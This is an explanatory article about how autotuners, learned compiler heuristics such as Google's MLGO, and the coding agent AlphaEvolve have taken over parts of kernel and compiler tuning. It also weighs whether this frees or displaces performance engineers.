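# Machine learning in low-level software engineering, and whether it frees or displaces the engineers who did the work

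## Hand-tuned code and the engineers who write it

Low-level software engineering is the writing and tuning of code that works closely with a computer's hardware. Most programmers use languages that hide the details of the chip. Low-level engineers build the layers underneath, such as the routines that carry out a neural network's arithmetic, or the compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a chip can run and optimizes them for speed or size. Their job is mostly to make programs produce the same answers in less time or on fewer machines. For decades, a small number of specialists did this largely by hand. Machine-learning systems now write or replace a good deal of this code, and it is unclear what will happen to the specialists.

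Much of the work concerns kernels, which are small routines that each carry out one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. (An operating system's kernel is something else.) An accelerator is a chip built for heavy parallel arithmetic, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Performance engineers make code run faster on given hardware, by writing kernels or by other means.

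### One matrix multiplication at many speeds

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's running time. In *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, a series from the compiler company Modular, Taha, Liu and Wang (2025) profiled Llama 8B on two NVIDIA B200 chips and found that over 83% of the time went to some form of matrix multiplication. To compute each entry of the resulting matrix, a program multiplies the numbers in a row of one matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the other and adds up the products. The core of a GPU version fits in four lines of code, which ran at 5 trillion operations per second on a B200. NVIDIA's own library, cuBLAS, reached 1,763 trillion.

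Part of that gap comes from special matrix units on the chip, which the four lines leave idle. Simon Boehm's *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022) gives a cleaner demonstration, because he kept the chip, the number format and the arithmetic fixed and didn't use the matrix units. He multiplied two 4092 by 4092 matrices on an NVIDIA A6000, which takes 137 billion operations and requires moving at least 268 megabytes to and from the GPU's main memory. His first kernel took half a second, while at the chip's advertised rates the arithmetic would take 4.5 milliseconds and the memory traffic about a third of a millisecond.

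Memory traffic slows that kernel. It starts one thread (one strand of execution) for each entry of C, and every thread fetches its row and column separately. For N by N matrices, N² threads each read 2N numbers, or 2N³ in all. With N at 4092 and four bytes per number, the worst case is 548 gigabytes of traffic, about two thousand times the minimum, and the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

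The standard remedy is tiling, in which the programmer cuts the matrices into blocks, or tiles, small enough to fit in the fast memory on the chip. A group of threads copies one tile of A and one of B into that memory, does every multiplication the two tiles allow, adds the results to a running total and goes on to the next pair. If a tile measures T by T, each number fetched is used in T multiplications, and the traffic falls from 2N³ to 2N³/T. Tiles of 32 by 32 bring the 548 gigabytes down to about 17. The same idea applies to registers, the fastest storage on the chip, where each thread holds a small block of results.

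| Boehm's kernel, step by step | Billion operations per second | Share of cuBLAS speed |
|---|---|---|
| One thread per entry | 309 | 1.3% |
| Neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses | 1,987 | 8.5% |
| Tiles in fast on-chip memory | 2,980 | 12.8% |
| Eight results per thread | 8,475 | 36.5% |
| Sixty-four results per thread | 15,972 | 68.7% |
| Wider memory reads and writes | 18,237 | 78.4% |
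| Better tile sizes, found by search | 19,721 | 84.8% |
| One more level of tiling | 21,779 | 93.7% |

Boehm's last version runs about seventy times as fast as his first. The first big gain took two lines of code. GPU threads run in groups of 32, and the hardware merges their reads when the addresses are adjacent, so Boehm only had to change which thread computed which entry. The compiler removed certain repeated reads on its own, which made Boehm's precaution against them redundant. But it did not combine four reads from main memory into one until he specified in the code that the data were aligned; he thinks the compiler had no way to verify this. Reaching nearly 80% of cuBLAS's performance took him two weekends, and the next fifteen percentage points took four more.

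Tile size also affects how the work spreads over the chip. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background* (2023) gives an example on the A100, a GPU with 108 processors, each of which handles one large tile at a time. A result matrix that divides into 108 tiles keeps every processor busy for one round. Widening that matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544, or half a percent, produces 117 tiles. Nine of them need a second round, which leaves 99 processors idle and roughly doubles the running time. Smaller tiles would spread the work more evenly but reuse less data. In a later part of the Modular series, Taha, Liu and colleagues (2025) met the same problem with a multiplication from Google's Gemma 3 model. Tiles of the usual shape occupied 128 of the B200's 148 processors, and reducing one side of the matrix instruction from 256 to 224 produced exactly 148 tiles.

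The order in which tiles are processed also affects speed. Tiles that run at the same time can share cached input if they are near each other in the matrix. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, another engineer's worklog, reports a rise from 400 to 660 trillion operations per second after a reordering that did not change the arithmetic. The effect can be smaller. In *Tile Scheduling*, jonahsamost puts the loss from naive ordering and two related omissions at around 20% on an otherwise top-speed kernel.

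### Why experts did it by hand

No formula gives the best tile size for every case without too much computation, so engineers write a heuristic, a rule of thumb that software uses to make such decisions. cuBLAS has one that picks a tile shape from the dimensions of the matrices. Compilers have many, including the rule for when to inline a small function, which means copying its body into the code that calls it. Software can also test the options instead of following a rule. NVIDIA notes that some AI frameworks have a mode that times every available implementation before training starts and picks the fastest. An autotuner works similarly, searching over numerical settings for fixed code and keeping the fastest.

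Boehm wrote a small autotuner to search about 400 sensible combinations of his kernel's five settings. The best combination on an A6000 GPU used tiles of 128 by 128. On an A100, the best used tiles of 64 by 64, and the A6000's best combination ran about 5% slower. He could not explain why these settings were fastest, and called the method "very unsatisfying".

A kernel can have many more than five settings. Colfax Research (2023) lists the choices for one matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's H100: the shape and memory layout of the matrices, the number of thread groups, the shapes of blocks and clusters, the depth of the pipeline, the precision, and which special instructions to use. Each choice multiplies the number of combinations, and each combination is in effect a separate program. In NVIDIA's cuTile language, for example, tile sizes are constants, and the compiler generates specialised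 machine code for each value. Boehm found that cuBLAS contains hundreds of kernels for matrix multiplication at just one precision.

Chips also change faster than the code. Boehm's method, carried over to the H100, reaches 4% of cuBLAS's speed. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100* notes that the comparison is unfair because cuBLAS uses the chip's matrix units and his kernel does not. Using those units, however, required a different kernel, built on instructions missing from NVIDIA's main programming guide and a memory layout that the worklog found was wrongly documented. Blackwell, the next generation, added a separate memory for results and changed the best order of operations again. Vendors' own experts also do not cover every chip equally well. CloudRift's *Surfacing a 60% performance bug in cuBLAS* reports that a home-made kernel ran batches of large multiplications about 1.6 times as fast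 as cuBLAS on NVIDIA's 5090, although cuBLAS stayed ahead on two related chips.

Firms paid for this labour because small percentages are worth a lot on a large fleet. At Meta, whose code serves more than three billion people, a slowdown of 0.1% can add significantly to power consumption, and the company runs a detector that catches slowdowns as small as 0.005% (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Zoomer* (2025) makes the same point about AI hardware, where each percentage point of utilisation matters across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Meta's *Strobelight* (2025), an account of the tools that measure where its servers spend their time, describes an experienced performance engineer who noticed that a heavily used advertising service was copying a list it only needed to read. Finding the problem took skill, but fixing it took one character, an ampersand, which saved an estimated 15,000 servers a year.

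Few people can write top-class kernels. In *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, the blogger maderix guesses that a few hundred people worldwide can, but the figure isn't based on a count.

### Search before language models

Automation came to this field long before language models. In the 1990s two projects, FFTW for Fourier transforms and PHiPAC for matrix multiplication, began to generate many versions of a routine and time them. Their best-known successor is ATLAS, a self-tuning library for linear algebra. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) argued that hand-tuning had become untenable because it took "many man-months" of highly trained people for each machine, and by the time the code was ready the machine was well on its way to being obsolete. An optimisation for one chip could also slow the program down on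 the next.

The method behind ATLAS required someone to isolate the routines that took the most time. It also needed a way to produce many variants of them, either by changing numerical settings or with a program that writes programs, along with reliable timers and a search procedure that discarded bad variants quickly. ATLAS could then tune itself to a new machine in hours. The first release of a popular compiler for Sun's UltraSparc chip could use only 16 of the chip's 32 floating-point registers, and a later release could use them all. Engineers working by hand would have had to tune a separate library for each release, but ATLAS only had to run its search again.

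People still wrote the code generator, the timers and the search, and the same division of work held when neural networks created demand for thousands of new kernels. TVM, an open-source compiler for deep learning, took a description of a computation and searched for a fast program, but only within a template that an expert had written for each operation. By 2020 its templates ran to more than 15,000 lines. The auto-scheduler for Halide, a language first used for image processing, needed no templates. It built programs one decision at a time and used a learned model to drop unpromising ones before they were finished. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed the weakness of that approach by training such a model on 20,000 finished programs. The model ranked finished programs well but half-built ones badly.

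Ansor, a system that generates code for neural networks, evaluates only complete programs. It starts from the mathematical definition of the computation and applies a short list of rules to produce "sketches", which fix the structure of the loops. It then fills in the low-level choices at random, from billions of possibilities, and improves the results by evolutionary search, mutating and recombining the better programs. A cost model trained on real timings from the chip estimates the speed of thousands of candidates in seconds. Compared with the best existing systems, Ansor made neural networks run up to 3.8 times as fast on an Intel processor, up to 2.6 times on an ARM processor and up to 1.7 times on an NVIDIA GPU. It needed no hand-written templates, though experts still had to write the rules that produce the sketches.

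### Why the work suits machine learning

All these systems rely on an evaluator, an automatic test that checks whether candidate code is correct and scores its speed or size. The evaluator in *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It compiles the candidate, runs it on random inputs of several sizes, and compares the output with that of a trusted kernel, allowing a small numerical error. It then runs the kernel three times to warm up, times fifty more runs, and takes the average. No person has to read the code. Few other kinds of software can be scored this easily, and a learning system can use the score as its training signal or to guide its next attempt.

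Engineers follow a slower version of this loop. Han and colleagues describe an engineer who searches pages of profiling data for the one bottleneck that matters, rewrites the kernel, debugs it and measures again, losing time at every switch between tasks. Their evaluator has limits. Random tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, and timings depend on the conditions in which they are taken. Whaley and colleagues warned in 2000 that a timer must reproduce the state of memory in real use, since code looks faster when its data are already in the cache. People who knew the hardware still had to decide what to test and how to time it.

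### Three outcomes for engineers

One possible outcome is relief, in which machines take over the tedious work and engineers spend the time on something better. People have hoped for this since the tools first appeared. Whaley and Dongarra, in *Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software (ATLAS)*, called producing such code "a tedious and time consuming task". *How to Build Agents to Generate Kernels for Faster LLMs* (Rafati, Li and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial led by staff of the chipmaker AMD, still described writing custom GPU kernels as "hard and tedious". Evidence of relief would show that the same engineers spent fewer hours on routine tuning, that jobs and pay held up, and where the hours went. A statement that a tool saves time is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what the engineers did with the time saved.

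Engineers may also come to write less low-level code and spend their time building evaluators, choosing problems and reviewing what machines produce. If so, the change should be visible in what employers ask for in job advertisements and interviews, and in who signs off on code before it ships.

The third possibility is displacement, in which demand for workers falls because a machine does tasks they used to do. The signs would be a drop in openings or pay for performance engineers relative to comparable programmers, while the amount of tuning holds steady or grows. The comparison is essential because hiring can fall across the whole industry for other reasons.

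One employer can show signs of all three. Meta reports that AI agents now investigate slowdowns and propose fixes, cutting about ten hours of diagnosis to thirty minutes and freeing engineers to work on new products. Engineers who used to spend their mornings on triage now review the agents' analyses. The programme also saves more power each year "without proportionally growing the team". This could be displacement, if Meta would otherwise have hired more people, or equally it could be relief, if the extra savings come from fixes that engineers "would never get to manually", as Meta says of many of them. Meta gives no headcount that would show which it is.

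## A neural network in place of a compiler rule: Google's MLGO

Autotuners such as ATLAS look for the fastest version of one routine on one machine. A compiler's heuristics apply to every program it translates, so improvements and mistakes in them have much wider effects. Google's engineers began with the heuristic for inlining, which decides when to copy a function's code into its callers. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced that heuristic with a small neural network in LLVM, the open-source compiler that Google uses for its C and C++ programs. Academics had studied the idea for years, but to the team's knowledge nobody had fully integrated machine learning into a complex part of a real-world compiler before.

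### Why inlining is hard to decide

Inlining avoids the overhead of a function call and lets the compiler simplify the copied code for each caller. If a caller always passes zero, for instance, the compiler can remove every branch that deals with other values. But each copy takes up space, and a program that grows too much can slow down because its instructions no longer fit in the processor's cache.

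The choices also depend on one another. Qian and Trofin (2022), in *MLGO*, a blog post about the same project, give the example of a function foo that calls bar, which calls baz. Foo becomes short and simple only if the compiler inlines both calls. Real programs contain thousands of functions, and even thirty calls allow over a billion combinations of inlining choices. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, note that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The compiler must also choose before the result is known, because the translation into machine code and much of the simplification come later.

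LLVM's hand-written rule estimates the cost of inlining each call. It goes through the body of the callee (the function that would be copied) and adds up the cost, simulating the clean-up that would follow. Where the caller passes a constant, the rule works out which instructions would disappear. It then compares the cost with a threshold, which depends on factors such as how often the call runs and whether the programmer marked the function for inlining. Callees that consist of a single block of code, or that contain many vector instructions, get a bonus. Sometimes the rule puts off inlining a call, because inlining the caller into its own callers first may save more. Engineers tuned the rule for years, and Chen and colleagues count 2,115 lines of code in it, excluding comments and blank lines.

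Trofin and colleagues saw two limits to this way of working. People can tune a rule against only so many benchmarks, and each extra program property it considers adds code that someone must maintain. A learning system can train on thousands of files and find useful combinations of properties without anyone writing them out. The team started with code size because it is easy to measure and, unlike speed, does not vary from run to run. Size also matters on phones and on devices that must fit their software into a fixed space.

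### Inlining as a series of scored choices

Nobody knows the best choice at a given call, so there were no correct answers for a network to imitate. Trofin and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, in which a system improves by trial and error. They described inlining as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence, where what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The state is the call graph (the map of which functions call which) together with the call under consideration. The action is 1 for inlining and 0 for leaving the call alone. The compiler then updates the graph and moves to the next call, with no element of chance. Leaving a call alone earns a reward of zero, and inlining it earns the number of bytes saved:

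reward = size of caller before − size of caller after + size of callee, if the compiler can delete the callee

Suppose inlining a 50-byte callee grows the caller from 100 to 130 bytes. If nothing else uses the callee, the compiler deletes the original and the reward is 100 − 130 + 50 = 20. If the callee must remain, the last term is zero and the reward is −30.

Inlining a call can be right even if it increases code size at first, because it can make a larger saving possible later. Say two callers share the 50-byte callee, and each would grow by 20 bytes if it were inlined. Inlining the first call scores −20, because the second caller still needs the original. Inlining the second scores −20 + 50 = 30, because the original can then be deleted. Together they save 10 bytes. Under a rule against any immediate loss, the compiler would inline neither call and save nothing.

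The team could not use this formula directly because the compiler does not yet know during inlining how large a function will be in machine code. Instead, they scored each file as a whole by subtracting its compiled size with inlining from its compiled size without it. This gives the network a single score for a whole series of decisions, which does not show which ones helped. Trofin and colleagues acknowledged that training this way takes more data and may produce a worse network.

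The full call graph was also too much to process at every decision, so engineers reduced it to eleven numbers, or features. Three count the caller's blocks of code, the blocks that run only under some condition, and the places that use the caller. Three more describe the callee in the same way. Another three give the call's position in the call graph, an estimate of its cost and its number of constant arguments. The last two count the functions and calls in the file. The team did not expect the reduction to hurt, because the hand-written rule used roughly the same information.

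### Two ways to train the network

The engineers first trained the network to copy the decisions of LLVM's existing rule, so that trial and error could start from a reasonable level. They then tried two methods of improving on those decisions.

The first, policy gradient, works on the individual decisions. (A policy is a decision rule that replaces a heuristic, in this case the network.) The network produces a probability of inlining, and during training the compiler picks its actions at random according to those probabilities. After a batch of n compilations, the basic form of the method changes the network's weights, θ, as follows:

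θ ← θ + α · (1/n) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) is the probability the network gave to the action taken at step t of compilation i, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. α scales the update. Rᵢ is the total size reduction, and Bᵢ is a baseline, such as the reduction LLVM's own rule achieves on the same file. The update makes every action in a compilation more likely if the network beats the baseline, and less likely if it does worse. Because this treats good and poor actions in the same compilation alike, it takes many compilations to tell them apart. The team used a refinement of this method called proximal policy optimization.

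Evolution strategies, the second method, ignores individual decisions. It makes many copies of the network, adds random noise εᵢ to the weights of each, compiles with every copy, and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

F is the total reward and σ is the amount of noise. This method is simpler to build, since the compiler does not have to record its decisions, and engineers can apply it to problems that do not fit a Markov decision process, but it needs far more computation. Trofin and colleagues trained three networks on an internal search application of more than 28,000 files and compared the results with those of -Oz, LLVM's setting for minimizing code size.

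| Training method | Hidden layers | Size reduction | Parallel workers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 2 | 4.95% | 100 | about 12 hours |
| Evolution strategies | 2 | 3.74% | 488 | about 60 hours |
| Evolution strategies, deeper network | 4 | 5.94% | 488 | about 150 hours |

Multiplying workers by hours gives about 1,200 worker-hours for the first network and 73,000 for the third. The last percentage point of size reduction therefore took about sixty times as much computation.

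The networks also worked on programs outside the training set, with reductions of up to 7%. Four months later, after both the programs and LLVM had changed, the savings had shrunk somewhat but remained. This mattered for adoption because a network that needed constant retraining would have burdened every team using the compiler.

Some of the gain may come from weaknesses in the old rule that engineers could also fix without machine learning. Slides from LLVM (2025) describe an inliner that tries inlining a call and simplifies the result, because LLVM's usual approach models later simplifications poorly. It cut code size by up to about 4% but slowed builds somewhat. MLGO's advantage is that it reduces code size with little extra work during compilation.

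### A fixed network and unchanged transformations

Engineers finish training the network before they release the compiler. They convert it to machine code and build it into the compiler with its weights fixed. The same source code and settings therefore always give the same output, which build systems rely on to avoid recompiling unchanged files. On one large file, inlining took 10% longer with the network, which added about 1% to total compile time. Memory use rose by 0.65%, and the compiler grew by 115 kilobytes.

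A poor choice by the network can make a program larger or slower, but it cannot make the program compute the wrong answer. The network decides only whether to inline a call that the compiler may legally inline. Hand-written code checks legality and follows the programmer's instructions, such as a "no inline" mark, and the code that does the inlining is unchanged. *Machine Learning*, in LLVM's documentation, makes this separation the first step in any such use. Because the network's choices cannot change a program's answers, MLGO's evaluator only had to count bytes, whereas a system that writes whole kernels must test their answers.

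A network that inlines too freely could leave later stages of the compiler with huge functions, so the engineers capped how much a file's instruction count may grow. Unusual inlining choices may also expose old bugs elsewhere in the compiler. According to notes from a 2024 workshop of LLVM developers, such bugs "are still compiler problems" as long as the compiler remains responsible for correctness, and compiler engineers already know how to handle those.

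### Register allocation

MLGO's other use is to speed up programs through register allocation, the compiler's choice of which values occupy the processor's registers at each point in a program. A processor has few registers and can calculate only with the values in them. The period during which a program needs a value is called the value's live range. When a new value needs a register and none is free, the compiler may evict another by adding instructions to store it in memory and load it back later. These instructions slow the program down, so it helps to evict a value that the program won't need for a while.

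The network chooses which live range to evict, and the rest of the allocator stays as it was. Engineers added a limit here too, set by default in LLVM's *MLRegAllocEvictAdvisor.cpp* to 100 evictions per live range. Qian and Trofin report that the network let a set of large data-centre applications handle 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second, and that the gain lasted for months after deployment. In the lecture *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, Trofin says that even improvements of 0.5% to 1% matter a lot at Google.

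Speed is much harder to score than size. A benchmark takes time to build and run, needs a dedicated machine, and has to resemble the real workload. The team preferred to estimate the reward from profiles, which record how often each part of a program runs. For register allocation, Trofin and colleagues proposed counting the extra moves between registers and memory, weighted by how often they execute. This estimate leaves out much of what happens in the processor's caches and pipelines. According to the LLVM workshop notes, Google's training method for register allocation "was not very good", and the engineers had to produce many networks to find one that had any effect.

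This difficulty has limited MLGO's scope. LLVM's documentation lists only two learned heuristics, inlining for size and eviction in register allocation. The team was already working on inlining for speed in 2021, but Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *Magellan*, slides for an LLVM developers' meeting, still described inlining for speed as difficult for neural networks because the reward is hard to model in data centres.

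### Where Google has used it

Fuchsia, an operating system that Google runs on its Assistant devices, was the first project to use MLGO. It adopted the inliner in about 2020, and Qian and Trofin report that its compiled C++ files shrank by 6.3%. Trofin dates the other deployments to 2022: Chrome on Android, cloud software that has to fit a fixed boot partition, and register allocation for services such as Search and the database Bigtable.

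The inliner was still in production in October 2025, when Chen and colleagues listed mobile Chrome, Fuchsia and the Google Search app on Android as products using it. Google had trained the network it used at the time about two years earlier, and Chen and colleagues found that it performed about as well as a C++ rule generated by a language model.

In Chrome, the network's goal didn't always match the product's. An experimental change to Chromium's build settings turned the inliner off for high-end Android phones. The network had been trained to save space, and Chrome scored about 2% better on the browser benchmark Speedometer 2.0 without it. A Chromium build file otherwise leaves the inliner on by default for Android versions compiled on Linux. An engineer had to measure the trade-off and decide that owners of high-end phones would prefer the speed.

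Using MLGO takes more effort outside Google. LLVM contains the necessary code but still uses the hand-written rule by default. A team that wants the network must build the compiler with a model it has trained itself or with one of those the project occasionally releases. The training code hosted by Fuchsia supports policy gradient but not evolution strategies. In *mlgo AOT*, mtrofin proposes storing the weights separately and suggests that LLVM could then ship with a "sufficiently good" design that users train further. Development continues, with MLGO meetings and proposals listed on LLVM's forum up to February 2026.

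### The compiler engineer's job

Trofin and colleagues considered three situations in which a compiler engineer would deal with a learned policy: creating it, improving it, and fixing a regression that blocks a release.

To create a policy, the engineer no longer has to invent the thresholds and bonuses or adjust them by hand. Trofin describes the hope of moving to "feature extraction rather than manually fine-tuning knobs". Someone still has to choose the features and write code that computes them quickly. Engineers also have new work, such as collecting representative programs, defining the reward and running the training. Before release, they must remove the randomness that let the network explore and check that the network still works. Some of this work reaches people who don't normally work on compilers. A guide from Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, shows its engineers how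 to compile their software with a trained network and compare the sizes.

Machine learning may also take over some of the work of designing features. In 2025, LLVM's *[RFC] Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* proposed giving the inliner access to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a learning system derives from the code. Adding them to the existing features cut size by up to a further 3.8%. VenkataKeerthy (2025), who presented the method to LLVM developers, aims to reduce the effort of designing features and eventually to replace the hand-made ones.

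Improving a policy usually starts with a complaint that some program has become larger or slower. Under the old system, an engineer would find the cause, change the rule, run the benchmarks and start again if something else got worse. With MLGO, the engineer first adds the problem case to the training set and retrains. If that fails, someone must study the network's decisions to work out what information it lacks, which takes much the same skill as before. As a last resort, the engineer asks a machine-learning expert to try another training method. Trofin and colleagues compare this to the rare occasions when engineers rewrite a whole part of the compiler.

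A regression just before a release leaves no time for such an investigation. Engineers facing one have traditionally changed a threshold, added an inlining instruction to the source code, or turned the optimization off for the affected file. With MLGO they have no thresholds to change, but they can still use the other two fixes, and they can also go back to an earlier network. The team also suggested training a special network for the problem file, since a single workstation could produce a reasonably good policy within a day. That helps only engineers who already have the training system set up. In 2021 the proposals for improving policies and unblocking releases were largely plans, and the team said it had less experience with either.

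An engineer with a blocked release can also return to the hand-written rule for the affected file, but only if the rule still works. The rule remains LLVM's default, and MLGO first trained its network to imitate the rule and also used it as the baseline to beat. So engineers still have to maintain the old code, even though the network replaced it in certain products. Trofin and colleagues give no figures for engineering hours before and after, so any savings are hard to measure. Training also created new work, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues listed "No need to manually train a new model" among the advantages of generating C++ instead.

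### Maintaining a rule that nobody can read

An engineer can read a hand-written rule to see why the compiler didn't inline a call. A neural network has only weights to inspect, which LLVM's developers stored as a binary file because they would learn little from comparing two versions as text. If 2,115 lines of inlining rules are hard to maintain, a network that engineers can't read could be harder.

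Trofin and colleagues accepted that people would not understand the network but argued that they did not need to. Heuristics had become complicated because engineers kept adding cases by hand, and requiring a readable policy would again limit how many features it could use. Engineers could still see the network's inputs and outputs. They could test whether a feature was missing by adding it and retraining, and the earlier training cases would guard against new regressions.

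Experience since then supports part of this reply. A network trained about two years earlier was still in use, and according to the LLVM workshop notes, teams at Google needed to retrain only when the mix of feature values in their code changed. But retraining is a weaker answer when the reward is unreliable, as it was for register allocation. An engineer can then improve the score without improving the program, and has no readable rule to explain why.

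The code that supports the network also needs maintenance. Grossman (2025), in *[MLGO] Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis (PR #167271)*, proposed removing code that had once estimated function sizes to supply immediate rewards during training. Google's training methods no longer used it, and it had been "a bit of a maintenance burden for a couple of years". Each new use of a network adds more supporting code. By 2026, Chen and colleagues, including Trofin, were warning that repeating the integration for other parts of a compiler, or for new chips, could be expensive and slow.

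## Decision rules written by a language model: AlphaEvolve and Magellan

MLGO's network shrank programs more than LLVM's hand-written rule did, but engineers could not read the network, and each new use required building another network into the compiler. A language model can instead rewrite the rule as ordinary source code, which engineers can read and compile. Google does this with AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs, tests and revises code in a loop. Magellan, a later project, applies AlphaEvolve to compilers.

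### How AlphaEvolve searches

To start a search, an engineer supplies a working program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the lines that AlphaEvolve may change. The program can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same answer, but it has to be complete. The engineer may also add background, such as instructions or research papers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

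1. AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
2. A Gemini model answers with edits, each giving the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, which produces a new program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The program enters the database with its score, and the loop begins again.

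AlphaEvolve keeps the highest-scoring programs along with some that differ from them, for example in length or complexity, and it maintains several separate populations. If it always picked the highest scorer, its database would soon hold mostly near copies of one program. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many of the candidates, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones. To save time, AlphaEvolve runs small tests first and gives longer tests only to the candidates that pass, since a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.

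Ansor also mutated and recombined programs, but within rules that experts had written. AlphaEvolve doesn't need experts to list the permitted changes, because a language model proposes them. FunSearch, its predecessor from 2023, could rewrite only a single function of ten to twenty lines and used millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve rewrites hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. The evolutionary loop also contributes to the results. When Novikov and colleagues turned it off by giving the model the same starting program every time, the results got worse on both of the mathematical problems they tried.

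### Tile sizes, attention and job scheduling

Google's engineers write custom TPU kernels for training Gemini, and each kernel needs a tile size for every matrix shape it handles. They could choose the size with either an autotuner or a heuristic. An autotuner finds good sizes, but researchers have to stop and run it again whenever a shape changes. A heuristic works immediately for any shape, but writing a good one takes detailed knowledge of the chip, the kernel and the compiler.

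AlphaEvolve wrote a new heuristic for one important matrix-multiplication kernel. The team collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users worked with, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The search scored each candidate heuristic by its running time on real TPUs. The best one made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' heuristic had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of training time. As with MLGO, a poor choice could slow the program down but not change its results, because the heuristic picks only the tile size.

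In a second experiment, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the central operation in language models. It edited the intermediate code that Google's XLA compiler had produced for the kernel on GPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the kernel became up to 32.5% faster, and Novikov and colleagues report a further 15% speedup in the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. Engineers seldom edit this intermediate code, because compilers already optimize it heavily and its format is meant for debugging. The gain therefore came mostly from work that nobody had been doing by hand.

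The smallest program had the widest effect. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can strand resources when a job uses up a machine's memory and leaves its processors idle, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory, then

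score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would take 90% of the processing capacity and 10% of the memory scores about −10. The rule thus steers jobs to machines where they will use up both resources at a similar rate. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and had been in production for over a year when Google announced it.

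Novikov and colleagues chose this formula over deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind MLGO. They say the formula performed better, and that engineers could understand it, debug it and predict what it would do.

### Weeks of work in days

Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cut the time for optimizing kernels "from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments". Novikov and colleagues, writing at the same time, say the work used to take several months and add that kernel engineers can now concentrate on "more strategic, higher-level optimization problems". Neither account gives the hours people worked before and after AlphaEvolve. The "days of automated experiments" may not include the time people spent collecting matrix shapes and building the evaluator.

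The claim is still good evidence that a machine took over the search for a tiling rule, since Google uses the result in training. It is weaker evidence that this freed the engineers, since Google published nothing about how they used the time saved.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. By then AlphaEvolve had improved the rule that determines when Spanner, Google's distributed database, merges its stored files. This reduced write amplification, the amount of data written to storage per unit of data the user asked to save, by 20%. New compiler strategies had cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. According to the update, AlphaEvolve also found better cache replacement policies in two days, work that had previously taken months.

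*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that can be used to check that last claim. A cache replacement policy determines which data a processor discards when its cache is full. AlphaEvolve rewrote such policies in C++ for a simulated processor, and each was scored by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. On recorded workloads from Google's data centres, the policy that AlphaEvolve wrote in two days was 8.2% faster than the standard rule of discarding whatever has gone unused longest. The best earlier policy was 2.9% faster than that rule.

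The months in the comparison are an estimate of how long it would take to design such a policy by hand. The earlier policies were not designed for these workloads, on which the one AlphaEvolve started from ran 9.5% slower than the standard rule. AlphaEvolve progressed more slowly on SPEC 2006, a set of benchmarks that specialists had studied for years, taking 18 days to gain 0.9 percentage points over the best human policy. Gupta and colleagues asked the designers of earlier policies how long their work had taken, and concluded that AlphaEvolve was three to five times faster. But the 18 days cover only the search, not the time people spent on the prompts, the simulation system and the checks afterwards.

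### Magellan: a rule with open settings

A compiler rule contains logic, such as "make inlining more likely if an argument is constant", and numbers, such as how much more likely. In Magellan, designed by Chen and colleagues, a language model writes the logic and an autotuner adjusts the numbers. The model writes a C++ rule in which the important numbers are settings, each with a default value and a permitted range. Magellan inserts the rule into LLVM, rebuilds the compiler, compiles a large program with it and measures the result. The autotuner tries other values for the settings while the logic stays fixed. AlphaEvolve then receives the best score and the logs, and the model writes the next version.

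The first test was inlining to reduce program size, the problem MLGO had started with. The evaluator measured the finished program, whereas MLGO's training had scored separately compiled files. As in MLGO, hand-written code checked that each call was legal to inline. Both versions of the experiment began with a rule that never inlined anything, ran for a day and a half, and did not use the autotuner.

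In one version, the model had to build its rule from 38 features that engineers had already defined for neural networks. Its best rule made Google's internal search application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. In the other, the model received only the call under consideration and had to find which of LLVM's functions would supply useful information. This search started with worse results and had more failures, but its best rule made the application 5.23% smaller. Choosing the features had been one of the main tasks left to engineers under MLGO, but here the model produced a better rule when it chose them itself.

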